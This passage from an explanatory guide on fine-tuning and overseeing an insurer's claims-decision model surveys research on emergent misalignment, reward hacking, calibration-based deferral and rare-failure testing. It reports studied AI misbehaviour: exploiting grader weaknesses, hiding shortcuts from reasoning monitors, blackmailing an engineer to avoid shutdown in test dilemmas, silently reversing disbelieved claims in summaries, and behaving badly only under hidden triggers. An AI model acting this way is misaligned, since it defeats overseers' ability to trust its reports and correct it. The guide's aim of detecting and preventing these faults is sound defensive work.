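Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing those directions at every step. If $h$ is the model's internal activity at some layer and the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the unwanted directions, the model continues with

$$h' = h - UU^{\top}h$$

so it can't use those directions while it learns. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to a model that had received no fine-tuning made up to 45.4% of its coherent answers misaligned. Both results are good evidence that these directions play a causal role, at least in this model.

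The intervention isn't ready for a claims model, because nobody yet knows whether the model would keep its skill at deciding claims. In the test, the intervention also removed the behaviour that the narrow training had taught, and the model's score on it fell from 0.902 to zero. That behaviour was giving reckless advice, so the loss may only mean that the model could no longer play a reckless adviser. A harmless fine-tune kept its full score under the same treatment, but Nadaf doesn't count this as independent evidence because the scoring rewards any answer that looks well behaved.

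Removing the directions from a model that was already misaligned got rid of only about a third of the misalignment, and three attempts to edit the weights after training failed. The insurer would therefore have to intervene during training, which requires access to the model's internals.

Some of Nadaf's other results don't fit the intent account well. After this model was trained on insecure code, between 1.8% and 5.2% of its answers were misaligned. After it was trained on insecure code requested for teaching, the range was 4.5% to 8.0%. Betley and colleagues found the opposite order in GPT-4o.

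A remedy that works for one dataset may also backfire on another. When Li and colleagues extracted a misalignment direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from the same base model trained on bad medical advice, misalignment increased.

### How often the effect appears

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the GPT-4o result and then repeated the experiment on 12 open models, using 240 prompts and two training runs per model. They counted a model as affected only if training on insecure code made it significantly worse than training on secure code. Only two models met this criterion in both runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, and both have more than 200 billion parameters. A few others met it in one run. These results are somewhat reassuring for an insurer training a model with a few billion parameters.

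They also found that misalignment usually appeared late, after the model had learned most of the task. They saved a checkpoint, or copy of the model, every five steps of a 40-step run. Misalignment appeared in seven runs. In five of these, the last checkpoint without it had already learned at least 90% of the task. In the other two, that checkpoint had learned 75% and 87%, and the average across all seven was 93%. OpenAI's fine-tuning service didn't offer the checkpoints they needed, so for GPT-4o they lowered the learning rate instead. That removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

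Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work. In their runs, models kept improving at the task after misalignment began to appear. The two findings are compatible, because the disagreement is mostly about how much task performance someone is willing to give up.

Whether stopping early is worthwhile for the insurer depends on the cost of errors. Suppose full fine-tuning cuts the claims model's error rate from 10% to 2%, and stopping early keeps 93% of that improvement. The error rate is then 2.56%, which means 560 more wrong decisions a year than with full fine-tuning. At 50 dollars each, they cost 28,000 dollars, a reasonable price for avoiding a misaligned model. At 20,000 dollars each, they would cost 11.2 million dollars if nobody reviewed the claims, but claims with such expensive errors need review even at a 2% error rate.

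Early stopping worked much less well when Schreiber and Goldstein trained the models on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned, and early stopping couldn't prevent this in any of them while keeping 90% of task performance. The comparison is a little unfair, because the test questions were about harm and safety, which overlap with the bad advice. Early stopping still prevented general untruthfulness in four of six cases. But an insurer shouldn't assume that a small model is safe regardless of its training data.

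Domingues and colleagues found no clear link with size at all. Their score for each kind of misbehaviour is

$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}}-r_{\text{before}}}{1-r_{\text{before}}}$$

where $r$ is the share of answers that show it. A score of 0 means no change and 1 means that every answer is now bad. Averaged over all datasets and eight kinds of misbehaviour, Ministral-3-14B scored 0.565, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.306 and Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.001. Ministral also lost nearly 7 points on ordinary capability tests, so some of its bad answers may come from lost ability. The Qwen model has an unusual design in which LoRA reaches fewer components, which might explain why so little changed. These are results from one training run per combination, but differences this large suggest that the choice of base model matters a good deal.

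### How much risk ordinary business data carries

Most of these experiments use deliberately bad data, whereas an insurer's archive consists mainly of reasonable decisions. The evidence on harmless data is fairly encouraging. Domingues and colleagues found that harmless counterparts to the bad data had almost no effect. In Nadaf's experiments, training on a mixture of harmless data from four subjects produced misaligned answers 1.0% of the time, compared with 26.9% for an equally large and varied mixture of bad data.

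Occasional mistakes in the archive probably won't change this. Betley and colleagues cite a study in which emergent misalignment appeared only when insecure code made up at least 75% of the training examples. An error rate of 5% in the adjusters' decisions would be far below that, though the threshold comes from code and may differ for claims.

Still, good answers to the same prompts aren't the same as real business records. Zhang and colleagues built two training sets from chemistry questions that people had asked online, one with the highest-voted answer to each question and the other with the lowest-voted. Both caused broad misalignment, although the low-voted answers caused more. Zhang and colleagues don't explain why the high-voted answers had this effect. Perhaps forum users are often blunter than developers want a model to be, and adjusters' notes can be blunt too.

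A systematic practice would worry me less in a small sample than in a whole archive, and insurers should look for one before training.

If adjusters routinely underpaid claimants who seemed unlikely to complain, or cited exclusions that didn't apply, most of the relevant examples would teach the model to mislead people. Those examples would be closer to the insecure code than to honest errors. No study mentioned here has tested such claims data, so we can only guess how far the misleading behavior would spread.

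The usual eight-question test could easily miss the kind of change that matters most to an insurer. Domingues and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code had a misalignment rate of zero on those questions but scored 0.18 for discrimination. A shift of that size would take a model from discriminating in 10% of test cases before training to about 26% afterwards. Models trained on a set of bad mathematics answers also had a misalignment rate of zero but scored 0.31 for deception.

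### Rewarding the grader's score instead of the work

Reinforcement fine-tuning can cause side effects even if nobody supplies a bad example. If the grader has a weakness, the model may learn to exploit it, which researchers call reward hacking.

Suppose the insurer's grader gives half its points for the right decision and half for a good explanation. One version of the model decides 90% of claims correctly and averages 60% for its explanations, so its score is 0.45 + 0.30 = 0.75. Another decides only 80% correctly but writes polished boilerplate that always gets full marks for explanation, so its score is 0.40 + 0.50 = 0.90. Training favours the second version, even though it makes twice as many wrong decisions.

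A model that learns to reward hack may also become misaligned in other ways. Betley et al. and Domingues et al. both cite 2025 experiments in which reward hacking, in one case on harmless tasks, led to this broader problem, called emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the effect was weak or absent in two smaller Qwen models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters.

Penalising the shortcuts can make them harder to see. Suppose the grader deducts points whenever the model's written reasoning mentions a shortcut. The model can avoid the penalty by not taking the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it, and a grader that looks only for mentions can't tell which happened.

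An insurer that reads its model's reasoning to spot problems should therefore not grade that reasoning. It can still grade the explanation sent to the claimant, since that is part of the work, but it can't treat a well-graded explanation as a reliable account of how the model reached its decision.

### Training a model to behave well

If training can spread bad behaviour, it might also spread good behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Their main tests put the model in fictional dilemmas where it could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

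They first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which it behaved well, but misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the training responses also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data. But training on cases like the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits of the model's general conduct.

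Better results came from a dataset in which users faced ethical dilemmas of their own and the model gave them careful advice. It reduced misbehaviour on the test as much as the largest set of test-like cases did, with only 3 million tokens instead of 85 million, and gave the best overall result in an audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI also generalised, cutting the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment.

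This partly supports the case for delegation, because it shows that developers can train good conduct that extends beyond the training examples. Kutasov and colleagues caution that their methods don't replace sound rewards and that their tests cover a limited set of situations. They also worked on general models with Anthropic's resources. The more immediate lesson for an insurer is that if the claims model fails a conduct test and is then trained on similar cases, passing the same test afterwards proves little.

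Training a model to behave well can also have side effects. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, asked models to summarise documents that were identical except for one central claim, which the model either accepted or disbelieved. Every model was less faithful to the documents it disbelieved, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. The gap grew most during preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. On sensitive subjects, one 70-billion-parameter model silently reversed the document's claim in 6.2% of its summaries before preference training and 46.9% after it.

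The documents were artificial, but the problem could arise in claims work. If a claimant describes symptoms that the model treats as medically implausible, an adjuster who reads only the model's summary may never learn what the claimant wrote. The general model could already have this fault before the insurer fine-tunes it.

### Checks before and after training

The insurer should start by having someone read a sample of the training data for conduct as well as accuracy, looking for misleading letters, invented exclusions and groups of claimants whom adjusters treated worse. If the insurer plans to use reinforcement fine-tuning, a few adjusters should also spend a day trying to get high scores from the grader with bad work.

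It should then run a set of behavior tests on the general model and keep the results. Without those results, it can't tell which faults the training caused. In Domingues and colleagues' benchmark, models gave deceptive answers to 46–70% of the relevant questions before any fine-tuning.

| Test | What to use | Warning sign after training |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Requests to invent an exclusion, backdate an invoice or reveal another customer's file | The model complies more often |
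| Open questions | Complaints, coverage questions and everyday requests, both as plain chat and in the claims format | Harmful or deceptive answers that the general model didn't give |
| Paired claims | Claims that are identical except for the claimant's name, age or nationality | The two decisions differ more often |
| Summaries | Letters containing both plausible and implausible statements | The summary changes or omits the implausible ones |
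| Grader | Outputs that both the grader and adjusters score | The grader's scores rise and the adjusters' don't |

The insurer should save checkpoints during training and run the tests on several of them, not only the last. If a later checkpoint does worse on conduct and barely better on claims, the earlier one is the better choice. The insurer can also train a second model on the same prompts with carefully corrected answers. If only the model trained on the archive misbehaves, the archive's answers are the cause, and the insurer should fix them.

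The insurer should keep some test questions out of training permanently, so that it still has an independent test after trying to fix a problem. Even a clean result would not rule out every problem. Domingues and colleagues cite 2026 research in which some remedies left models that passed standard tests but still misbehaved when a particular context triggered it.

These checks cost much less than reviewing every claim, which would cost the insurer 400,000 dollars a year. If an adjuster reads 1,000 answers from the general model and 1,000 from the fine-tuned one at 4 dollars each, the checks cost 8,000 dollars. Repeating them after each retraining costs about 4,000 dollars.

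## Using the model's confidence to decide which cases a person sees

Reviewing every claim costs the insurer 400,000 dollars a year, and in 98 checks out of 100 the model's decision was right. Checking only the claims that the model is likely to get wrong would be much cheaper. Deferral is an attempt to do this. Software gives each decision a confidence score, lets decisions with high scores take effect and sends the rest to an adjuster. Whether this is safe depends mostly on how many errors get high scores, because nobody sees those errors before they take effect.

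### From a confidence score to a threshold

The insurer first needs a confidence score for each claim. If the model answers with a single word, the score can be the probability it gives that word. For example, if it gives "deny" a probability of 0.93 and "approve" 0.07, its confidence is 0.93. The insurer can also ask the model to state how sure it is, or run it several times on the same claim and count how often the answers agree.

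To set the threshold, the insurer takes a few thousand claims that weren't used in training and has adjusters decide them carefully. It runs the model on these claims, sorts the results by confidence and checks how the error rate changes as confidence falls. The model alone then decides every new claim that scores at or above the chosen threshold, and the rest go to a person. Researchers call a model with such a threshold a selective classifier, and the share of cases it decides alone is its coverage.

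### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for this in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model's decision on claim $x$ is wrong. Letting the decision through costs $p(x)C$ on average, where $C$ is the cost of an error. Sending it to a reviewer who never makes mistakes costs $r$. The insurer should therefore defer the claim when

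$$p(x)\,C > r$$

For an adjuster with catch rate $d$, the condition becomes $p(x) > r/(dC)$, which is the break-even rule applied to one claim at a time. If the confidence score $s(x)$ is accurate, so that $s(x) = 1 - p(x)$, the insurer should defer whenever

$$s(x) < 1 - \frac{r}{dC}$$

With a 4-dollar review and an 80% catch rate, the threshold is 90% confidence for 50-dollar errors and 99.975% for 20,000-dollar errors.

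When the cost of an error varies between claims, the insurer should rank them by expected cost, not by confidence alone. For example, a house-fire decision with 99.9% confidence and an expected cost of 20 dollars should go to an adjuster before a windscreen decision with 70% confidence and an expected cost of 15 dollars. The same ranking is best if adjusters can review only a fixed number of claims, or if the insurer caps the average loss on the claims it lets through. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that the best strategies for these versions of the problem differ only in their cut-off.

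Chow's rule assumes $p(x)$ is known, but *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that it is enough to know which side of the threshold a case falls on. If an error costs 50 dollars, for example, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 95% or 99%, because both are on the same side. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) argues that a single threshold is no longer the best choice when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. An insurer could set one threshold for approvals and a stricter one for denials.

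### What deferral saves and what it misses

Suppose that the claims model's confidence is fairly informative, and the least confident 10% of claims contain 60% of its 2,000 errors. The other errors might be spread like this:

| Claims ranked by confidence | Claims | Errors | Error rate | Review pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least confident | 10,000 | 1,200 | 12% | 42 dollars |
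| Middle | 30,000 | 600 | 2% | 250 dollars |
| Most confident | 60,000 | 200 | 0.33% | 1,500 dollars |

If adjusters review only the first group, the insurer pays $40,000 instead of $400,000. The adjusters catch 960 of the 1,200 errors in that group and miss 240. The other two groups contain another 800 errors, which take effect without review, so 1,040 errors remain.

| Claims reviewed | Errors that take effect | Yearly cost if an error costs 50 dollars | Yearly cost if an error costs 20,000 dollars |
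|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 100,000 dollars | 40 million dollars |
| Least confident 10% | 1,040 | 92,000 dollars | 20.8 million dollars |
| All | 400 | 420,000 dollars | 8.4 million dollars |

When each error costs 50 dollars, deferral is narrowly the cheapest of the three options. Its advantage is largest when the cost per error is in the middle range. At 300 dollars per error, deferral costs 352,000 dollars a year, compared with 600,000 without review and 520,000 with full review.

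At 20,000 dollars per error, the 800 confident errors cost 16 million dollars. Reviewing the other 90,000 claims would cost 360,000 dollars and prevent 12.8 million dollars of losses. Skipping that review would save money only if those claims contained no more than about 22 errors. For that, nearly 99% of the model's errors would have to fall in the least confident tenth of claims, and only 60% do. Better adjusters wouldn't change this, because they would review only the deferred claims, which don't include the 800 confident errors.

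### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good or bad in two separate ways, calibration and discrimination. In a perfectly calibrated model, the answers that receive 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts $n$ answers into bins by confidence and averages the difference between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin:

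$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Discrimination is how well the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

A claims model that reports 98% confidence on every claim and gets 2% wrong is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for deferral because they are all the same. A model that always reports 60% when it is right and 55% when it is wrong is badly calibrated, yet a threshold between the two would catch every error. With that threshold, the insurer would defer only 2,000 claims, at a cost of $8,000. The ranking assumed in the table above has an AUC of about 0.83.

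Developers often improve calibration by rescaling the scores after training. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) explains why this does little for deferral. A rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order leaves the same claims in the bottom tenth. In the paper's tests on image classifiers, temperature scaling, the most widely used method, reduced calibration error but barely improved deferral. Averaging five separately trained networks helped most, because it reordered the cases. Calibration matters if the insurer takes its threshold directly from Chow's formula, but only the order matters if it sets the threshold by counting errors on labelled claims.

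### How fine-tuning changes the scores

Fine-tuning can greatly improve a model's calibration and still leave many errors with high confidence. In *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model to predict whether a reader of a Luxembourgish news site would like or dislike a comment, given the reader's earlier reactions. The model answers 1 or 0, so they could read its confidence from the probabilities of the two digits. An insurer could do the same with a model that answers "approve" or "deny". The researchers tested the model on 13,759 reactions from readers not in the training data.

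After training, the model's accuracy rose from 53.6% to 75.8%, and its calibration error fell from 0.2004 to 0.0056. Its mean confidence rose from 0.75 to 0.78 on right answers and fell from 0.72 to 0.66 on wrong ones. That is a clear improvement, but the model's confidence in a typical wrong answer was still well above the 0.5 of a coin toss.

These results don't conflict. If a model with accuracy $a$ is perfectly calibrated, the gap between its mean confidence on right and on wrong answers is

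$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(s)}{a(1-a)}$$

where $\operatorname{Var}(s)$ is the variance of its confidence scores. Such a model can separate its right answers from its wrong ones only to the extent that its confidence varies from case to case. Some of the overlap here was probably unavoidable, because the same reader may react differently to similar comments on different days. Claims usually have firmer answers, so a claims model might do better.

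Even an average calibration error of 0.0056, or 0.56 percentage points, is too large for the most expensive claims. It hardly matters at a threshold of 90%, but for $20,000 errors the insurer has to tell a 0.025% chance of error from a 0.1% chance. The calibration error is 22 times the break-even rate of 0.025%.

Results on longer answers are more mixed. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compares twelve confidence scores before and after supervised fine-tuning, using six models and three tasks: translation, questions about a passage, and school mathematics. The scores got worse in 112 of the 216 combinations of score, model and task, and better in 104; 43 of the declines and 47 of the improvements were statistically significant. The study concludes that the direction of the change could not have been predicted from the model before training. The paper calls this "calibration", but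 it measures how well the scores rank answers by their true quality, which is closer to discrimination.

The nearly even split may be partly an artefact. Some of the twelve scores rise with confidence and others fall, and the published results don't seem to adjust for this. On one task, for example, the average token probability improved by 0.626 while the average token entropy, which normally falls as confidence rises, worsened by 0.638. Average token probability, the score closest to what an insurer would use, improved in 13 of 18 combinations of model and task, and four of the five declines were in mathematics.

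The study also tested whether the scores could pick out correct answers to questions about common misconceptions. They became less useful for this in 35 of 72 cases, but how well they worked after fine-tuning matters more than whether they got worse. The AUC of average token probability after fine-tuning ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 across the six models, all far below the 0.83 in the running example.

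This is partly because supervised fine-tuning rewards a model for giving high probability to the recorded answers. In the experiments, this tended to raise the probability of most outputs, including many that had not improved. On some tasks, confidence was also slightly higher for outputs that resembled the training data, whether or not they were right. One more pass over the training data could lower the ranking measure, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is random, by as much as 0.29. An insurer should therefore reset its threshold after every retraining, using fresh labelled claims.

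### Training a model to state its confidence

Another approach is to train the model to state its confidence accurately. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, did this with GPT-4.1-mini and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They asked each training question several times and measured how often the model gave its most common answer. They then trained the model to state, as its confidence, how often answers with that level of agreement had been correct. For example, if answers with 90% agreement were right 60% of the time, the model was trained to give a confidence of about 60%.

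The table shows the results for GPT-4.1-mini after training on the first three subjects together.

| Test questions | AUC before | AUC after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic subjects (trained) | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| School mathematics (trained) | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| Trivia (trained) | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Common misconceptions (new) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
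| Medicine (new) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Law (new) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

Accuracy stayed about the same, so the better scores didn't come from better answers. The gains only partly carried over to new subjects, and on questions about common misconceptions the calibration error nearly doubled. An insurer could see similar problems when it receives a new kind of claim.

The training didn't transfer reliably between two ways of expressing confidence, either. A model trained to rate its confidence in single answers was no better at choosing which of two questions it was more likely to get right, and training on such comparisons didn't improve its ratings. Training on both together raised the AUC to 0.79 in medicine and 0.66 in law. Steyvers and colleagues also tried training on the raw agreement figures without converting them to accuracy. Discrimination hardly changed, but the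 calibration error was 0.27 higher, so the conversion, like rescaling, mainly improved calibration.

Without this kind of training, a model's stated confidence may be worthless. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) audited the small language model that Apple lets outside developers use on its devices, a general model that Apple has not fine-tuned for a task. On factual questions, its stated confidence averaged about 99% and separated right answers from wrong ones slightly worse than chance (an AUC of 0.47). A classifier using 15 visible features of the answers, such as length and hedging, reached only 0.55. An app that referred answers to a person only when the model stated low confidence would refer almost none.

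Repeated sampling worked much better. Pandey and colleagues had the model answer each question five times and withheld the answer when the five disagreed too much. Accuracy on the answered questions rose from 43% to 83%, but the system answered only 28% of all questions. At that rate, an insurer would send 72,000 of its 100,000 claims to adjusters. A fine-tuned claims model is far more accurate to begin with, so it should need to defer far fewer claims.

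Checking for agreement also misses errors that the model repeats. About 17% of the answers that passed were still wrong, mostly for this reason. For example, a claims model that always misreads the clause on lodgers would give the same wrong answer each time, and that answer would pass.

### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods choose the threshold with a mathematical guarantee. The insurer takes $n$ labelled claims and scores each one as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right decision. It then sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the error it will tolerate. With 999 claims and $\alpha$ at 1%, that is the 990th score.

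Suppose this score is 0.7. For each new claim, the software keeps every decision that the model gives a probability of at least 0.3. If the model gives denial 0.95 and approval 0.05, only denial remains, and it takes effect. If the split is 0.6 to 0.4, both remain and an adjuster decides. With only two possible decisions, the method is the same as a confidence threshold of 0.7.

The guarantee is that the set of remaining decisions $\hat C(X)$ contains the right decision $Y$ with high probability:

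$$\Pr\bigl(Y \in \hat C(X)\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha$$

If the new claim comes from the same source as the 999 labelled ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of 1,000 positions among them, so it has a 99% chance of falling in the first 990. An error gets through only if a wrong decision is the only one left, so on average at most 1% of all claims, or 1,000 a year, go through with an error. To lower that limit to 0.025%, the insurer would need at least 3,999 labelled claims. With fewer, the required position lies beyond the end of the list, and every claim goes to an adjuster.

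Other methods control the error rate among accepted answers directly, a distinction that *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) sets out. No method can avoid a certain amount of deferral. If the model errs on a share $\mu$ of all cases and the insurer wants at most $\alpha$ among those it lets through, it must defer at least

$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

of them, as Kotte (2026) shows in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* To get from 2% to 0.5%, the insurer has to defer at least 1.5% of claims. That minimum assumes a perfect ranking. In the running example, deferring 10% only brings the error rate among the remaining claims down to 0.89%.

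All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the calibration cases. The technical condition, exchangeability, is that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change their probabilities. New policy wording or a hailstorm can violate this condition. Kotte set thresholds for general models on one dataset and applied them to another, in settings where the models' ordinary error rate was above the target. The error rate still exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers. Adjusting the threshold as feedback arrived did not bring the error rate down to the target in any of those 14, although it helped a lot when the data changed gradually.

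A guarantee can also hold on average and fail for the cases that matter most. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, tested conformal methods on 15 datasets in which one class was rarer than the other, including card fraud and equipment failure. The standard method met its overall target, but in the worst cases its set of possible answers included the right one for less than 1% of the rare class. Calculating a separate threshold for each class raised that share by an average of 61.7 percentage points. The study used conventional models on tabular data, but the same arithmetic applies to claims. If only 1% of claims deserve denial, a model could wrongly approve all of them and still meet a 99% guarantee.

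Salem, Pontes and Böhm (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, make the same point about groups defined by subject or style, and extend the guarantee to each group. On the harder of their two benchmarks, however, some models met the target only by answering nothing. To protect each group in this way, an insurer would need separate thresholds for house fire and windscreen claims, with enough labelled claims of each kind.

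### Where confident errors come from

Some confident errors come from the training labels. If adjusters used to misread the lodger clause, the fine-tuned model has learned to deny those claims with high confidence. A calibration test that uses the same archive counts these denials as correct, so the calibration error stays low, and the conformal guarantee covers agreement with the adjusters' decisions, including the wrong ones. The claims used to set the threshold therefore need new labels from people who check the policy.

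Other errors come from unfamiliar insurance claims. Rabanser and Papernot tested image classifiers on increasingly distorted pictures, and on cancer scans from a hospital that had supplied none of the training data. As the images moved further from the training data, deferral became worse at picking out the classifiers' errors. The insurer would most want the model to defer on these unfamiliar cases.

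Suppose again that 5,000 of next year's claims are unfamiliar and the model gets 30% of them wrong. If its confidence on these claims is unrelated to whether it is right, and a tenth of them fall below the threshold, adjusters see only 150 of the 1,500 errors. The other 1,350 take effect and, at $20,000 each, cost $27 million. A rule that sends every claim from a new product or region to an adjuster, regardless of the model's confidence, would catch many of these errors.

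To find the remaining confident errors, the insurer has to have people check some of the decisions the model was confident about. A random sample of 1,000 from the 90,000 claims that go through would cost 4,000 dollars to check and should contain about nine errors, though adjusters may not catch them all. If several of the errors they find involve lodgers, the insurer can send all claims involving lodgers to a person, however confident the model is.

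## Testing for rare and costly failures

Checking 1,000 of a model's decisions is enough to find common errors but reveals little about rare ones. For claims where an error costs $20,000, the insurer needs to know whether the error rate is below 0.025%. A model with ten times that rate would still make no errors in 1,000 claims about 8% of the time, so the insurer needs a much larger test to show that the rate is below 0.025%.

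### The rule of three

Suppose the model decides $n$ test claims and gets all of them right. If its true error rate is $p$ and errors are independent, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The usual way to find the highest error rate that is still plausible is to look for the one that would have given a perfect result only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

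$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the rule of three, if the model handles $n$ cases without a failure, the insurer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $3/n$, because a model with a higher rate would pass the test less than 5% of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who have not yet had a complication with a procedure. A surgeon with 60 uneventful operations can rule out only complication rates above 5%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, call the approximation very accurate for large $n$.

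To show an error rate below 0.025%, the insurer needs 3/0.00025, or 12,000, claims without an error. If the insurer finds one error, it has to add the chance of exactly one error to the chance of none and solve again, which replaces the 3 with 4.74. Each further error raises that number.

| Errors in the test | Replaces the 3 in the rule | Claims needed to show a rate below 0.025% | Claims needed to show a rate below one in a million |
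|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 12,000 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 19,000 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 25,200 | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10.51 | 42,000 | 10.5 million |

The insurer should choose the size of the test in advance. If it plans for 12,000 claims but extends the test to 19,000 whenever it sees exactly one error, a model whose error rate is right at the limit passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

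A model's true error rate also has to be far below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. At half the limit, 0.0125%, it would get through 12,000 claims without an error only 22% of the time. At a tenth of the limit, it would pass 74% of the time. The current claims model, with a 2% error rate, would probably fail within the first hundred claims.

### What the test costs

At 4 dollars a check, 12,000 claims cost 48,000 dollars, or 2.4 times the cost of a single error. The ratio doesn't depend on the price of a check. The break-even error rate is $r/(dC)$, so the test needs $3dC/r$ claims at $r$ dollars each, and the total is

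$$\frac{3dC}{r}\times r = 3dC$$

With a catch rate $d$ of 80%, the test always costs 2.4 times $C$. If checking a house-fire claim properly takes 60 dollars of an adjuster's time, the break-even rate rises to 0.375%. The insurer then needs to test only 800 claims, which again costs 48,000 dollars.

Reviewing every expensive claim costs 400,000 dollars a year for an insurer with 100,000 of them, so the test is a bargain if the model passes. An insurer with only 5,000 house claims a year would need 2.4 years to collect the 12,000 required for the test. It may as well keep reviewing every house claim during that time, since the reviews supply the evidence for the test.

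The test is impractical for the most expensive errors. If an error costs 5 million dollars, the break-even rate is one in a million. The test then requires 3 million claims without an error, which would cost 12 million dollars and take 30 years at 100,000 claims a year.

### Lessons from aircraft software

Engineers faced the same problem long before language models. Standards for civil aircraft required less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test software that may fail on only one in a billion ten-hour flights. A single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

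Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a period without failures implies about the future. For an observer with no prior opinion about the software, the chance that it runs for a further time $t$ without failing, after a failure-free time $t_0$, is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After any period without a failure, then, the chance of another equally long one is only 50%. The same rule applies if we count claims instead of hours, so a model that has decided 12,000 claims without an error has a 50% chance of getting the next 12,000 right, and about an 11% chance of getting through a full year of 100,000. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) similarly predicts that events nobody saw during a language model's development will become prominent once many people use it.

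The insurer may well have an opinion of the model before testing it. If its last five fine-tuned models all turned out to be reliable enough, that counts in favour of the sixth. Littlewood and Strigini considered this argument and found that it adds less than people hope. If the insurer starts out knowing nothing about its success rate, $n$ successes in $n$ attempts give the next attempt a $(n+1)/(n+2)$ probability of success, which is 6/7 after five successes. That leaves a one-in-seven chance that the sixth model isn't reliable enough, which is far too high if an error costs 20,000 dollars.

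A rate of 0.025% can still be proven. Butler and Finelli use the word "ultrareliability" only for failure rates below one in ten million per hour. They also allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but process them quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system with one input a day needs 1.3 years of testing to reach their target, and one with an input a month needs 16 days. A claims model is somewhat similar because it can decide thousands of archived claims overnight, although establishing the right answers is slow.

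In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier paper and came to a similar view. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the doubt was now about the method for deciding which outputs were correct. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit on the reliability that can be demonstrated, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

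### What the calculation assumes

The rule of three holds only if the test claims are drawn the same way as the real ones. A perfect score on archived claims doesn't show how the model will handle claims unlike those in the archive. If 1% of incoming claims are unfamiliar and the model gets 30% of those wrong, they alone add 0.3% to the overall error rate, which is 12 times break-even.

The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every error. If the adjusters who mark the test catch only 80% of errors, the insurer needs 15,000 clean claims instead of 12,000. That correction works only if they miss errors at random. If the adjusters and the model misread the lodger clause in the same way, testing more claims will not expose the mistake. The test can also count correct decisions as errors. If the reference decision is wrong in one claim in a thousand, a perfect model will appear to fail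 12 times in 12,000 claims, and someone will have to investigate each case.

Test evidence applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper limit on the damage this could do. They see no way to gain confidence in a repaired program except to run it for a long time without a failure. Retraining a language model changes far more than a typical software repair does, because even a small adapter affects how the model processes every claim.

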